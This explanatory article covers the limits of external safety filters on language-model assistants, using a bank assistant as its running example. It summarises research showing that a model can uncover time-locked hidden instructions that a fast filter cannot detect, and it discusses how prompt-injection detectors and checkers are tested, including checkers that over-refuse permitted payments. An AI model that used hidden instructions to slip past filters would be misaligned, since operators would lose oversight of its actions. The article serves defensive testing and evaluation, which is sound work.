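Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number *t* times in sequence, which more computers can't speed up. If *t* is large enough, a powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and a fast filter doesn't, so a prompt could contain an instruction that only the model can uncover. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, no fast filter can distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones.

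They also prove that checking the answer can fail even if the checker runs longer than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the checker can look up, such as the eventual consequences of a business plan. Another result covers filters that rewrite prompts, and it relies on an assumption about watermarks (hidden signals in text) that survive the rewriting.

Ball and colleagues prove that filters outside a model fail for some models, but they don't prove this for every model, so their conclusion that such filters can't make a model safe goes further than their theorems. The model in the main proof solves hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that seemingly contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This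 is a good reason for caution when an operator doesn't trust its model, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail at a bank.

### What the limits leave open for narrow assistants

None of these results shows that an assistant with a few permitted tasks must fail. Glukhov and colleagues describe an exception in which software can match each request to a short list of approved templates, such as "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]", and pass on only the template. The bank could have a template for "Pay [amount] to [payee on file]".

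The designer can check every template in advance. The software might still choose the wrong one, but it can't produce a task that isn't on the list. It discards the customer's wording, so instructions hidden there never reach the model. The proof by Ball and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes that ordinary prompts vary widely, and here there are only a few dozen templates. The blanks in the templates should accept only values that code can check, such as an account or a date, because a blank for free text would let hidden instructions reach the model.

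The disadvantage is that customers can do only what the designer anticipated. A customer who wants to know why a payment failed may find no template for that question. The bank could reasonably accept free text for explanations and use templates for anything that moves money or opens an account. The theoretical limits would still apply to the explanations, where a mistake usually does less harm.

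### Testing with paired cases

A checker that blocks every transfer would score perfectly on a test made up of forbidden transfers. To catch this, the bank can write its test cases in pairs, as Zhao and Lin did, with a forbidden and an allowed version of each transfer, and give credit only if the checker gets both right.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) includes 120 pairs in which the same sentence is harmless in one context and malicious in the other. Prompt-Guard, a detector, caught 90% of attacks in the main test, but it also flagged most of the harmless cases in the pairs. As a result, it got both cases right in only 9.2% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each case.

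Jing and colleagues used four versions of each operation, two permitted and two forbidden. The two permitted versions are often allowed for different reasons, such as a direct grant in one and an accepted handover from a colleague in the other, and a checker may recognise only one of these. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests checkers for images, keeps the image the same and changes the policy. The bank could similarly test the request "Send $450 to my landlord" under two limits. It should pass when the limit is $500 and fail when it is $400. A checker that gives the same verdict both times isn't applying the limit it was given.

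### Measuring both kinds of error

The bank should report missed violations and false refusals separately, and count the cases in which the checker gives no usable decision. In one test by Jing and colleagues, two versions of a checker built on the same model let through none of 80 forbidden operations, so a count of blocked violations alone would not have distinguished them. But the first version completed 71 of 80 permitted operations, while the second completed only 10. The second version often produced output that the software couldn't read, and the software blocked the operation each time.

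Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, combine security and usefulness in one score:

*value = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate*

The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers who never succeed. The session completion rate is the share of ordinary users who get through a session without a blocked request. It would be 67% for the 20-request session above. The operator chooses *λ*, between 0 and 1, according to how much it values usefulness.

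Suppose a strict checker stops 95% of attackers and lets 67% of ordinary sessions finish, while a looser one stops 85% and lets 90% finish. With *λ* at 0.5, the looser checker scores 0.875 and the strict one 0.81. With *λ* at 0.2, the strict checker scores higher, at 0.894 to 0.86. The bank might use the lower *λ* for payments and the higher one for general questions.

The result also depends on which ordinary requests go into the test. Pfister and colleagues found that results for most of their defences differed greatly between general chat messages and harmless messages written to resemble violations. They also found that strict system prompts made answers shorter even when the assistant didn't refuse. Neither of the two rates measures that loss, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers.

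### Repeating the tests

Language models can give different verdicts on the same case, so a single test run may be misleading. Jing and colleagues ran one checker three times on the same 160 cases. It let through 3 of the 80 forbidden operations in the first run, none in the second and 14 in the third. The number of permitted operations completed also varied, from 41 to 71.

The number of different cases matters as well. If a checker makes no mistakes on *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about:

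*3 / n, with 95% confidence*

To show that a checker misses fewer than 1% of violations, the test bank would need about 300 different forbidden cases, and the checker would have to catch them all. Running 30 cases ten times each wouldn't be enough, because the repeats show how much the verdicts vary on those 30 cases but not how the checker handles new ones.

Good behaviour in a test also doesn't show what the assistant could have done. Zhou and Zhang recommend examining both the agent's behaviour and the unauthorised actions that its permissions still allow. If the assistant never paid a stranger during the test but the payment system would have accepted such a payment, the bank is still relying on the model not to make one.

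### Retesting after every change

Updating a model can make an unchanged checker less reliable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

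A common accuracy measure would have missed this. It tests whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, and the update shifted the scores of both, so harmful prompts still scored higher. The measure changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons.

The worst case involved turning a basic text-predicting model into a chat assistant, a bigger change than most operators make. But ordinary upgrades caused problems too. In one of the four comparisons between successive releases of a chat model, false alarms more than doubled. In another, false alarms nearly disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts the classifier caught fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who tracked only customer complaints would probably have mistaken that upgrade for an improvement.

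To correct the false alarm rate, the operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. This requires no new labels, and it brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result. The operator has to protect the stored prompts, because when harmful prompts made up just 1% of the set, the new threshold could end up so high that the classifier caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

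Changes to the checker need the same care, because they can introduce new mistakes even when the total improves. Jing and colleagues fixed their checker's unreadable output and compared the result with a simpler version that had asked only for a verdict. The fixed checker completed 13 permitted operations that the simpler one had blocked, but blocked two that the simpler one had completed: a delegated refund and a handover between clinicians.

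They recommend listing permitted requests before the change and requiring all of them to pass afterwards. For the bank, the list might include paying the landlord, showing a customer's own balance and explaining the penalty for early withdrawal. If a new version refuses the $40 payment to the landlord, the bank should reject or repair it, even if it now handles many other requests correctly.
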